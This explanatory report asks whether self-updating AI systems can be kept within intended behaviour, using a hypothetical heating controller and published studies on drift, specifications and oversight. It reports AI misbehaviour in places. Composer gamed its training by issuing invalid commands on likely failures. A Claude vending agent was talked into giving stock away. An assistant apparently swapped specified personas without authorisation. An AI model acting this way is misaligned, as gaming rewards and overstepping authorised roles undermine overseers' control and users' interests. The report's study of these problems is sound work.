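# Can an AI system that keeps updating itself from device data be kept within intended behaviour?

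## How a system updates itself from device data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. Training compares the model's outputs with examples and adjusts the parameters so that the two match more closely. A simple statistical model may have two parameters, while a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions. For most models, training ends before release, and the parameters stay fixed until the maker publishes a new version.

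Some systems keep changing after release. They collect data from the thermostats, phones or code editors they run on, and use it to alter their parameters, stored records or program code. This lets them adjust to conditions their makers did not foresee, but it also means that the approved version may no longer be running anywhere a few weeks later. Whether the makers can keep such a system within intended behaviour depends on how it changes, and a heating controller is simple enough to show every step.

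### The heating controller

Suppose a company installs a heating controller in several thousand homes. In each home, the controller reads the temperature, decides how hard to run the heater, and uses the record of both to learn how that house responds to heating. It should keep rooms at 18 to 22 degrees Celsius and never let a room exceed 26.

The controller is hypothetical, but its components exist. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) uses readings at five-minute intervals from Ecobee thermostats whose owners chose to donate their data. *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (2026) reviews seven earlier thermostat studies, one of which fitted a separate thermal model to each of 87 houses in Massachusetts. In *Data-Driven Domestic Flexible Demand* (2024), the controller of a house with four heat pumps depends on a learned model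 of the house, which the researchers tested by predicting temperatures twelve hours ahead.

A controller needs such a model because it has to know what a heater setting will do before choosing it. A minimal version predicts the room temperature one hour from now:

next temperature = T + a × (O − T) + b × h

Here T is the room temperature, O the outdoor temperature and h the heater setting, from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). The system learns how a house responds by finding a, which measures how fast the house loses heat, and b, the number of degrees the heater adds in an hour at full power. With a = 0.05 and b = 2, a room at 20 degrees loses one degree an hour when it is 0 degrees outside, and the heater at half power adds that degree back.

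### One turn of the update loop

Say the controller updates itself once a week. One turn of the loop then has six steps:

1. It acts, setting the heater in each home according to the current a and b.
2. It logs the temperatures, the heater settings and every occasion on which someone changed the setting by hand.
3. It selects data, leaving out, for instance, the hours in which a sensor failed.
4. It proposes a change: new values of a and b that would have predicted the selected hours better.
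5. It checks the proposal on other data, and simulates cold mornings to see whether any room would pass 26 degrees.
6. It installs the new values if they pass, and otherwise keeps the old ones.

The following week's heating runs on whatever step 6 left in place.

Step 5 needs separate data because a model can fit the hours it trained on by matching one-off events, such as a party that warmed the living room one Saturday. The hours used in step 4 are the training data, and those held back to judge the result are the validation data. A system that tries many changes and keeps whichever scores best will gradually favour changes that happen to suit the validation hours, so holding data back once is not quite enough.

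The effect may be visible in Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, where a language model proposed changes to its own parameters over five rounds. Each round produced eight proposals. An automatic grader scored them on 500 mathematics problems hidden from the model and installed the best one, provided it beat the current version. Accuracy on those 500 problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, a gain of 2.50 points. On another 500 problems that played no part in any choice, the gain was 1.45 points. With samples this small some of the difference could be chance, but it points the way one would expect. (In the fifth round nothing beat the current version, which therefore stayed.)

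The same loop runs much faster in Cursor, a commercial code editor whose model for writing code is called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards, numbers that score each action. Training then shifts the model's parameters towards actions with higher rewards. The company tests the new version and releases it if the results show no significant loss of ability.

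### How the system's actions shape its data

In symbols the loop is short:

new system = update(old system, data)

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for the software around a language model and adds a second line stating that the data come from running the old system. If no proposal passes, the new system is the same as the old one. A self-updating system differs from a model trained on a fixed collection of examples because the old system is both the thing to change and the source of the evidence for changing it.

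In the heating model, a controller that works perfectly can produce data that don't determine a and b. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and the controller holds the house at 20 degrees with the heater at half power. The values a = 0.05 and b = 2 fit this exactly, with one degree lost and one gained each hour. So do a = 0.1 and b = 4, with two degrees lost and two gained. Any pair in which b is 40 times a fits without error. Even a year of such data, including colder nights, would not show which pair is right, because a steady temperature reveals only the ratio between a and b. Turning the heater off for an hour would distinguish the two pairs, since the first predicts 19 degrees and the second 18.

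The choice between the two pairs matters once the room is cold. At 16 degrees inside and 0 outside, an hour at full power raises the temperature by 1.2 degrees under the first pair and by 2.4 under the second. If a controller has settled on the first pair but the house follows the second, the room will warm twice as fast as the controller predicts.

Researchers get round this by deliberately varying the heating. *Toward a foundational thermal model for residential buildings* (2026) used data from 247 simulated homes under five control strategies. One strategy used no heating or cooling, and another scaled the load at random by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. A company has less freedom to do this in occupied homes, because the experiments can make residents cold.

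People complicate this further because they react to what the system does. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, learns from which suggestions people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. So showing a suggestion earns more than showing nothing only when p is above 0.25.

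Their training method uses the results of the model's own actions to estimate which way to shift its parameters, and the estimate holds only for the version that took those actions. So after every update the team has to release the new version and collect new data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But people can accept or reject only the suggestions they see, so as the model learns to withhold more suggestions, its log contains less about the cases where it made none, including any where it should have.

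Composer's training went wrong at the selection step. The team discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, reasonably treating them as faulty data. But discarded examples carried no penalty, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. To correct this, the team began counting invalid commands as failures.

### What can change

An agent is a model that carries out tasks in steps, using tools. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), divides an agent's changeable state into parameters, memory, tools and workflow. This report groups tools and workflow together as surrounding code and adds the procedure that makes the updates, which gives four things that can change.

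Stored memory is the easiest to picture. The controller might keep a note that one household airs the bedrooms at seven every morning, and heat accordingly without changing a or b. Notes are easy to read and delete. They can still do harm when applied outside the setting where they were right, which Chen and colleagues treat as a central risk. For example, a household's request for a warmer room during a week of illness would be wrong as a standing rule for all homes.

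Changing a parameter affects every decision that uses it. In the heating model, each parameter has a physical meaning, so an engineer can see that b = 40 is absurd. Most of a language model's billions of parameters have no meaning that can be read individually, so the practical way to learn what an update did is to run the model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models of several sizes access to their own parameters. A model with 9 billion parameters tested its edits and still submitted one that reduced the share of problems it solved from 47.5% to zero. A model with 27 billion parameters did better under a stricter procedure, in which the software tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times, and its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage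 points. Each session started from the original parameters, so the edits did not build on those from earlier sessions.

The surrounding code and tools include everything that feeds a model its inputs and acts on its outputs. In the controller, this would include the program that reads the sensors and the line of code that turns the heater off when a room gets too warm. Wei and colleagues report that, in one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote its own spreadsheet tools and kept them for later tasks. On the first task, this cut tool calls from 13 to 3 but took 54.9% more time. A separate tally showed savings from the second task onwards.

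The learning rule determines how data change the system: which hours count, which errors matter most, and how far a and b may move in a week. A change to the rule affects every later update, so its consequences may take several rounds of updating to appear. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes a research system in which an agent can alter a neural network's data, objective, update rule or architecture (the arrangement of its layers) while the network is still training. On a set of classical algorithm problems, the agent added layers of program code that raised accuracy from 33% to 79% at input sizes left out of the training data.

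### "Updating its own code"

SEAL, a research system described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), changes its model's parameters but not the program that runs the model. The model generates its own training examples and training instructions, and an ordinary training procedure uses these to produce new parameters. People often wrongly describe such updates as a system rewriting its own code. In a typical case, Improve the News' *MIT Unveils 'SEAL' AI Framework for Self-Adapting Models* included an optimistic reading in which systems like SEAL were "rewriting their own code".

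Other systems do change their own code. In *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022) trained a small model to edit its own source code. At each step the model produced eight altered versions, the software briefly trained each one, and the version with the lowest error became the new source unless the original did better. The edits were modest; one changed the width of a layer from 1,024 to 1,331. More recent coding agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, revise the whole program surrounding a language model but leave the model's parameters fixed.

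Zhang and Li's system falls in between, because the model writes a program that outputs a change to the parameters. The program leaves a record of the edit that a person can read and, if necessary, reverse.

The distinction matters for control because a system that may edit its own code can delete the line that cuts the heater off, whereas no change to a and b can remove it. Limits on parameters therefore do not protect against changes to code, and a reviewer who approves every line of code may still miss a harmful change in the parameters. Code is also easier to inspect. Wei and colleagues point out that engineers can read it and compare versions directly, while tracing a difference in behaviour to a change in parameters can take controlled experiments.

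### Where the training happens

When training happens on the device, each home's controller fits its own a and b, and the readings never leave the house. This protects privacy and tailors the controller to its building, but it also leaves the company with thousands of different versions, none of which it has tested individually.

With central training, homes send their readings to the company's server, which computes the update and sends it back. Engineers can examine the data and test one version thoroughly, but a bad update can reach every home on the same day.

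In the original form of federated learning, a server sends a shared model to each device, which uses its own data to calculate how the parameters should change and sends back only that change. The server then averages the changes, usually giving more weight to devices with more data. If 300 records from one home indicate that parameter a should rise by 0.01, and 100 records from another indicate that it should fall by 0.01, the shared value rises by 0.005, so the second home's model moves in the opposite direction from the one its data indicated.

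Google uses federated learning for Gboard, its Android keyboard, and its recent experience shows that what a system learns depends heavily on whose data it receives. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares an older system with its replacement. Under the older one, 35.5 million devices were at some point available to train a Japanese model, meaning they were on WiFi, plugged in and sufficiently charged, but only 8.5 million contributed over 38 days. The server was more likely to pick devices that were available often or at unpopular hours, so the keyboard learned disproportionately from people with particular charging habits.

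The replacement gathered 17.8 million contributions in about six days and used them all. It did so by having devices upload their training data in encrypted form, although many people take federated learning to mean that the data stay on the device. Only programs listed in a public log can process the data, and they run inside protected hardware that keeps the operator from reading the data. Since 2024, Google has defined federated learning by its privacy principles rather than by where the computation takes place, so a system described as federated learning in 2026 may not keep raw data on the device.

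### What is in use in 2026

Cursor's models are the clearest example of central training on a continuous cycle. Gboard is the clearest example of federated training, though its models come from training runs that last weeks and end in a release. For personalisation on the device, Daly and colleagues cite a system that Apple described in 2021, which combined personalisation with federated learning and led to models that Siri uses to recognise individual speech. Systems that change the code around the model are also in use in industry. *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an overview on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that agents at the video company Kuaishou propose changes, write the code and take part in live comparisons of old and new versions. Systems that alter their own learning rule, like doubleAI's, are still at the research stage.

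Most language models that people use stay fixed between releases. Chen and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call deployed models "largely static", and the Cursor team notes that most other providers release a new model only every few months. But an assistant's behaviour can change even when its model's parameters don't, if the software around the model has been storing notes or adding tools.

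## Intended behaviour, specifications and drift

The heating company wants comfortable rooms, no overheating and no wasted fuel. These goals can be tested only once they are expressed as numbers. A specification does this by defining a score for violations, a threshold, and the set of situations over which the score must stay within the threshold.

For the controller, the situations might be every hour from October to April in every home with a working sensor. An hour scores 1 if the room temperature is outside 18 to 22 degrees and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.01, rooms must be within that range for at least 99% of those hours.

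Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, write the general form like this:

average of φ(θ, x, y) over P ≤ δ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for the correct answer, φ for the violation score and δ for the threshold. P describes how often each situation occurs. In the experiments, φ is the error rate.

They then apply the same idea to the procedure that updates the model. An update procedure is safe, on their definition, if the updated model stays within the threshold whatever new data it receives, including data from broken sensors or from someone trying to do harm. The starting version must already pass. The definition demands nothing about how much the model learns, so a procedure that never changes anything qualifies. It also keeps P fixed, which means that if the homes change, the guarantee still concerns the old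 ones. (Their method for meeting the definition is a certified region, a set of parameter values all proved to pass.)

### Averages and prohibitions

October to April has 5,088 hours, and 1% of that is about 51. In a fleet of 4,000 homes, the company meets its threshold if every home is out of range for 51 hours, or if 40 homes are out of range all winter and the rest never are. To exclude the second outcome, it has to set a limit for each home as well as for the fleet.

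The 26-degree limit is stricter, because no number of comfortable hours makes up for a dangerous one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing limits for systems that learn from rewards. Applied to one home over one winter, the most useful for the controller are:

- the expected number of hours above 26 degrees is at most some limit
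- the probability of ever going above 26 degrees is at most some limit
- in every single hour, the probability of staying at or below 26 degrees is 1.

The probability of at least one bad hour cannot exceed the expected number of bad hours, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 per home also limits the probability to 1%. The reverse doesn't hold, because a home with a 1% probability of any bad hours could still overheat for weeks.

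*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to turn a limit on probability into a cost that a system can learn from. With a limit of 0.01 over a winter of N hours, each unsafe hour has a cost of 1 − 0.01/N and each safe hour has a cost of −0.01/N, so the total is the number of unsafe hours minus 0.01. Keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the probability within 1%, but it also rules out some controllers that would have met the probability limit.

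Only the last item on the list is a hard prohibition, and it concerns the temperature of a room, not just what the controller does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a model of the world, one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, an engineer can check the rule "the heater is off whenever the sensor reads above 25" without knowing anything about the house. But whether the rule "no room exceeds 26" holds depends on insulation, sunshine and whether someone is baking. A south-facing room can pass 26 on a bright day with the heater off, so the company would do better to prohibit heating above a certain temperature than to promise that rooms will stay below it.

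### What the specification leaves out

According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind researchers distinguish the ideal specification, which is what the makers want, from the design specification, which the makers actually use to build the system. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, notes that mismatches between the two also occur in engineering outside machine learning, and even outside software.

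Optimisation makes a gap between the specified objective and the intended one more harmful. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine with limited resources whose objective counts only some of the things a person cares about. They prove that if the machine's optimisation converges, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. This happens because the machine can trade any remaining amount of an omitted good for more of a good that the objective counts.

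Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Setting each value to 5 gives the best possible total, 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, the system raises each to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total drops to 14.1, even though the objective is at its maximum.

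The heating controller can go wrong in the same way. Its specification covers temperature but not fuel. People who come home to a cold house turn the heating up by hand, and the company counts each manual change as an error. The controller can avoid these errors by holding the house at 20 degrees all week while nobody is there. Every room stays between 18 and 22 degrees, well below 26, so the controller meets every written limit while burning fuel to heat an empty house, which the company never wanted.

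A warm room is only a means to a resident's comfort. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slight confusion between means and ends can cause problems. In its main example, a machine can stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards a goal. Each step it stays there has a true reward of −1. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, followed by a long stretch with no reward. If the designer's approximate reward gives the intermediate state M/20, the machine maximises that reward by never leaving. It then receives M/20 at every step, while its true average reward is −1.

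A limit on fuel would stop the controller from heating empty homes, but other omissions would remain. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few properties, like the controller's, are at level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measure can track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a system optimises for that measure (Goodhart's law).

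### What counts as drift

Drift is movement of a system's behaviour away from its specification, or from what its makers intended, over successive updates. Drift from the specification has a simple measure:

drift = violation rate of the current version − violation rate of the reference version

The reference version is a fixed version that the company has approved. Both rates must be measured in the same situations, because otherwise a change in the homes can look like a change in the controller.

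Suppose households insulate their homes, which halves the rate of heat loss, a, from 0.05 to 0.025. A controller that has stopped learning sets the heater to half power for an eight-hour night at 0 degrees outside. It predicts that the room will stay at 20 degrees, but in the insulated house the room reaches 23.7 by morning. The controller has not changed, but its prediction is now wrong because of distribution shift, a change in the situations in which the system operates.

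Now let the company update the controller on data from insulated homes. The violation rates, invented for illustration, might be:

| | Uninsulated homes | Insulated homes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 1% | 4% |
| Updated version | 3% | 1% |

If every home was uninsulated before and every home is insulated now, the company records a rate of 1% at both dates. Without the update, the shift to insulated homes would have raised it to 4%, so the update is wanted adaptation. But if some homes still have no insulation, their rate has tripled, because training on insulated homes has overwritten what the model had learned about uninsulated ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is one cause of drift, and it matters here only if the specification still covers uninsulated homes.

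Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) observe in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that if the ranking of software versions keeps changing, even defining a bad approval is difficult, because a version that looks bad this month may turn out to be very good next month.

Drift also differs from ordinary error. The reference version already gets 1% of hours wrong, so a single evening, whether cold or comfortable, is not evidence for or against drift. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines drift within a single task as beginning at the step where an agent's actions stop matching any acceptable way of finishing. The agent may still take some acceptable actions by coincidence after that step, so a spot check at one of those moments would find nothing wrong.

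The controller that heats empty homes has drifted from the intention, but the formula shows no drift because the controller's score is perfect. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) similarly distinguishes the total change in an agent's parameters, memory and other components from the part that its overseers can observe. Problems arise when the total grows much faster than the observable part. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes agents with fixed parameters whose behaviour shifts because shared memory feeds their earlier outputs back to them.

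### Whose intention, and when

A controller that learns to heat a living room to 27 degrees when the company has forbidden it has drifted, even if the residents are delighted. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an Anthropic Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock. It set prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. The paper counts movement away from either the agent's intended role or the user's current wishes as drift. Giving in to customers is therefore drift from the role, but refusing them may also be drift, because it can depart from what they want. A company that trains on user approval alone in effect puts users' wishes ahead of the intended role.

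The makers can be wrong. An elderly resident may need a warmer room than the limit allows, and the company may then raise the limit. This isn't drift, because someone with the authority to change the rule has changed it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines drift as an agent shifting its governing objective without authorisation from an authenticated source. An agent fixing a login fault can update a related security library without drifting, because its objective is still to fix the fault. If it goes on to speed up unrelated database queries, it has drifted.

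According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), any change in behaviour caused by continuous learning may count as a substantial modification if the maker did not foresee and test that learning in the conformity assessment, the formal check against the law's requirements. The system may then need a new assessment.

A controller can also violate its specification because the company has changed the specification. If the company lowers its range to 17 to 21 degrees to save fuel, a controller holding rooms at 21.5, which the old range allowed, will violate the new one without having drifted. To distinguish such cases from drift later, the company needs to keep dated copies of its specification and know which one each version of the controller was built to meet.

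A specification can also change without anyone deciding that it should. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a system with six specified personas that its developers moved to a new programming environment. Three of the six were then replaced with three others, apparently by an AI assistant in that environment. The system could still have passed a test of its behaviour against the deployed specification, so the paper recommends also checking that specification against the intended one.

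### Sixty small steps

Even with a good score and a stable specification, a company can lose a great deal by comparing each new version only with the last. Suppose compliance starts at 99%, and the update check accepts any version that is at most half a point worse than the one it replaces. After t updates, compliance can be as low as

99 − 0.5t

per cent, which is 69% after 60 updates. With weekly updates this takes about fourteen months. At the five-hour pace of Cursor's Composer, 60 updates take twelve and a half days.

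Setting a compliance floor two points below the reference version stops the fall at 97%. Four updates that each lower compliance by the maximum allowed bring it to that floor, and the check then rejects any update that would lower it further. No single update needs to look alarming, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes gradual drift in agents as producing no detectable anomaly at any one time.

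Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug need only be almost as good as the last, the approved drugs can get steadily worse. Feng and colleagues simulated the problem for diagnostic software. They judged each version on the share of ill people it detected and the share of healthy people it cleared, and allowed a loss of up to five points on either measure if the other improved. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, although each update improved one measure and stayed within the five-point limit on the other. When they compared candidates only with the latest approved version, both measures declined substantially. Comparing candidates with every previously approved version kept the decline under control.

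Their simulations also show a weakness in a fixed floor. In one, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Checking them against only the original version performed about as badly as approving everything. If learning raises the controller's compliance to 99.8%, a floor of 97% would still allow later updates to undo the whole gain and more. Measuring from the best version so far protects the gain but rejects more updates.

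### Why measurement sets the limit

A floor on the score protects only the behaviour that the score measures. If two versions of the controller give identical results on every measurement the company makes, but one heats empty homes, any check based on those measurements has to accept both or reject both. Accepting both allows the drift, while rejecting both blocks a good update. A company can therefore keep a learning system within intended behaviour only as far as it can measure that behaviour.

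One way round this is to leave the unmeasured behaviour alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine holds constant everything of value that its objective omits, any gain on the objective is a real gain. They acknowledge that it is difficult to get a machine to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

The theory of partial monitoring gives the argument a mathematical form. It studies repeated decisions in which the learner gets some feedback but never sees its losses directly. Suppose the controller decides each day whether to heat a home. It loses one point for heating an empty home and one for leaving an occupied home cold. There is no occupancy sensor, and nobody complains.

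The controller receives the same signals from a home that is always empty as from one that is always occupied, so it has to treat them alike. If it heats on 60 days out of 100, it loses 60 points in the empty home. If it heats on 40, it loses 60 in the occupied one. The best it can guarantee is a loss of 50, by heating half the time, which becomes a loss of 500 over 1,000 days. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, call such problems hopeless. In the worst case, every algorithm's regret, its extra loss compared with the best single action, grows in proportion to time. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains that this happens because several actions could each be the best one and the feedback does not show which one is.

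This changes if the controller can ask the household whether anyone is in, even with a heavy penalty of one point per question. Asking is never the best action on a given day, but with occasional questions the regret grows only as T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of days. Over a thousand times as many days, the regret is about a hundred times as large, so the average per day shrinks towards zero. If people complain when they are cold, the controller does better still, because turning the heating off reveals whether anyone is at home. The regret then grows roughly as the square root of T.

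### Correcting what nobody specified

The argument above is too strong if "measure" means a score fixed beforehand, because people recognise plenty of bad behaviour that they could not have listed in advance. For example, a family that returns from holiday to a warm house and a large bill can complain and tell the company to stop, even though nobody had written a rule about empty homes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some support for the objection. In a second version of their model, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can then change the objective or switch the machine off. They prove that this can produce steady improvement even though each objective is incomplete. The proof assumes that the person chooses the goods that matter most at that moment and remains able to intervene, and that the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative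 to the time between interventions. Without the assumption about waste, the safest policy in their model is to switch the machine off at once.

So the relevant measurements include people's reactions, but people can only react to what they notice. If the controller heats an empty house, nobody is there to object. People who are present may also miss slow change. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 case studies of how people judge the state of the natural environment and found that younger people tend to accept more degraded conditions as normal. This is only an analogy for heating, but a tenant who moves in after a year of drift never experienced the house when it was kept cooler in winter.

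A system can also learn the wrong thing from a correction. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table. If the robot cannot represent distance from the table as an aim, an ordinary learning method attributes the push to some other aim and adjusts that instead. Similarly, if a family turns the heat down before going out, a heating controller that can represent only a preferred temperature might learn that the family likes the house cold.

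Their remedy is for the robot to estimate how well any of its possible aims explains the push, and to learn little when none explains it well. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, reports that it reduced unintended learning when people corrected a real robot arm. The method works less well for systems that can represent many aims, because one of those aims will usually fit a single correction tolerably well. Bobu and colleagues expect such systems to need many more corrections before it becomes clear that none of their aims fits.

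Some changes in behaviour persist after an attempt to correct them. Tallam gave a language-model agent a description of itself as careful, replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories under the new description. The agent's decisiveness score rose from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the change remained. The test used five tasks and a second language model as judge, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

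Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, worry about a later stage, when a system still behaves well but has become harder to teach. They trained a small classifier up to a set limit, trained a second copy well beyond it, and then gave both the same correction. Accuracy before the correction was almost equal, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The correction raised accuracy on separate examples by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second. The results varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points, several times the difference between the two, so this is weak evidence of a real effect. A company could still easily adapt the test by giving every new version of its controller the same corrections and recording how much each one changes.

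## How a learning controller can drift while its errors shrink

A controller can drift even when its specification is sound and its sensors work perfectly. Engineers learned this in adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust their own parameters while running. Such a controller predicts the effects of its actions, measures what happens and adjusts its parameters to reduce the prediction error. Under some conditions, the error shrinks towards zero while a parameter moves ever further from its true value.

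*Robust Adaptive Control* (1996), a textbook by Ioannou and Sun, contains a case with a single parameter and an exact solution.

### An estimate that runs away

In the heating model, full power adds 2 degrees an hour. Suppose the controller knows how fast the house loses heat and subtracts that loss from its temperature record. The warming that remains is

y = 2u + d

Here u is the heater setting (h in the earlier formula) and d is the effect of sunlight compared with an average day, which the controller has no way to measure. It assumes that the warming equals q × u and has to learn q, whose true value is 2. Under its learning rule, q changes at the rate

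(y − qu)u

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Multiplying it by u makes q change faster when the heater's output is high, because that is when the data are most informative about the heater. This rule acts continuously, unlike the weekly updates described earlier.

The textbook case sets

u = (1 + t)^(−1/2)

d = (5/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4) − 2(1 + t)^(−1/2)

So heating fades as summer approaches. The sunlight term starts at −0.75, representing a dull spell, rises to about 0.2, and then fades more slowly than the heating. The (1 + t)^(−1/2) terms cancel in the sum 2u + d, leaving y = (5/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4).

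The function q = (1 + t)^(1/4) starts from 1 and obeys the learning rule. The prediction qu is (1 + t)^(−1/4), so the error is a quarter of that, (1/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4). Multiplying the error by u gives (1/4)(1 + t)^(−3/4), which is the rate at which q grows.

| Time t | Heater u | Sunlight d | Estimate q | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.125 |
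| 255 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 10 | 0.025 |

The estimate is exactly right at t = 15 but keeps rising. By the last row, which comes about seven months after the first if t counts half-hours, it is five times too high, yet the error is a tenth of what it was at the start.

q kept rising because the rule attributes all the warming to the heater, including the part caused by the sun. In the last row, the house warms by 0.125 degrees an hour, of which the heater supplies 0.02 and the sun 0.105. The controller uses only the total warming and the heater setting of 0.01. Their ratio suggests a value of 12.5, so q continues to rise towards that. Without the sunlight term, the same rule would have worked, and q would have been 1.9999 by this point.

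An update check that used validation data from the same weeks would score the wrong value, 10, above the true value, 2. The true value predicts 0.02 degrees of warming and is off by 0.105, while the wrong value is off by only 0.025.

The drift causes harm in the first cold snap. When it is 20 degrees inside and 0 outside, the unheated house loses one degree an hour, and the heater setting needed to hold the temperature is 0.5. A controller that uses q = 10 sets the heater to 0.1, which supplies a fifth of the heat needed, so the room loses 0.8 degrees in the first hour.

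The error is then large, so q starts to fall. If the controller's target stays at one degree of warming an hour and the sun adds no unusual heat, q takes about 34 hours to fall to 3. A controller that updated weekly would keep the bad value until its next update.

### Three remedies on the same numbers

The simplest remedy is to cap the estimate. Engineers call the general method projection. Whenever an update would take a parameter outside an allowed range, the controller moves it back to the nearest allowed value. With a cap of 3, the estimate reaches the cap at t = 80 and stays there all summer. In the cold snap, the controller sets the heater to a third and supplies two thirds of the heat needed, a much smaller mistake than it would make without the cap.

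The controller still drifts with a cap, which only determines where the drift ends. The cap also prevents the controller from learning the true value in homes that respond more strongly than the cap allows. In a small, well-heated flat whose true value is 4, a cap of 3 means the controller will always supply at least a third too much heat. The company has to choose the cap before it knows what the homes are like.

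A dead zone instead ignores small errors. The natural threshold here is 0.75, the maximum size of d, because sunlight alone then can't move a correct estimate. But the estimate q starts at the wrong value, 1, and with q at 1 the prediction error never exceeds 0.39 in summer, so the controller learns nothing all season. In the cold snap it runs the heater at full power and supplies twice the heat needed. The error of 1 is large enough to trigger learning, but q rises only to about 1.14 before the error falls to 0.75 and learning stops, so the controller keeps supplying 75% too much heat.

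A smaller threshold would permit more learning, but then sunlight could move the estimate again. Choosing the threshold requires knowing how large the disturbance can be, and the controller can't measure the disturbance.

The third remedy is to keep the heater setting varied enough to identify its effect, a condition called persistent excitation. For one parameter, it requires the average of u² over every period of some fixed length to stay above some fixed positive number. The fading heater fails it because u² is only 0.0001 by the last row.

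Suppose the company instead runs the heater at full power for one hour in late summer and turns it off for the next. If the sunlight is the same in both hours, the room warms by 2.105 degrees in the first and 0.105 in the second. The difference is 2 degrees, which is the heater's true effect. But the hour at full power would heat a resident's room from 24.5 degrees to 26.6, over the limit of 26.

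A gentler test disturbs the home less but gives a less accurate estimate. With the heater at a tenth of full power, the warming should differ by 0.2 degrees between the two hours. If passing cloud changes that difference by 0.1 degrees, the estimate is off by 1, so the company would need to repeat the test many times and average the results. With more unknown parameters, the heating must also vary in ways that separate their effects, because a steady temperature, as in the earlier example, reveals only the ratio of a to b.

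### The X-15

Adaptive controllers were flying before anyone had worked out this theory. The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had a flight control system called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gain. The gain is how far the system moves the control surfaces to correct a given error in the aircraft's rate of turn. In thin air the surfaces have little effect, so the gain has to be high, but in dense air the same gain would make the aircraft unstable.

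The system found the right gain by deliberately approaching instability. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. It needed no measurements of the air and no precise knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

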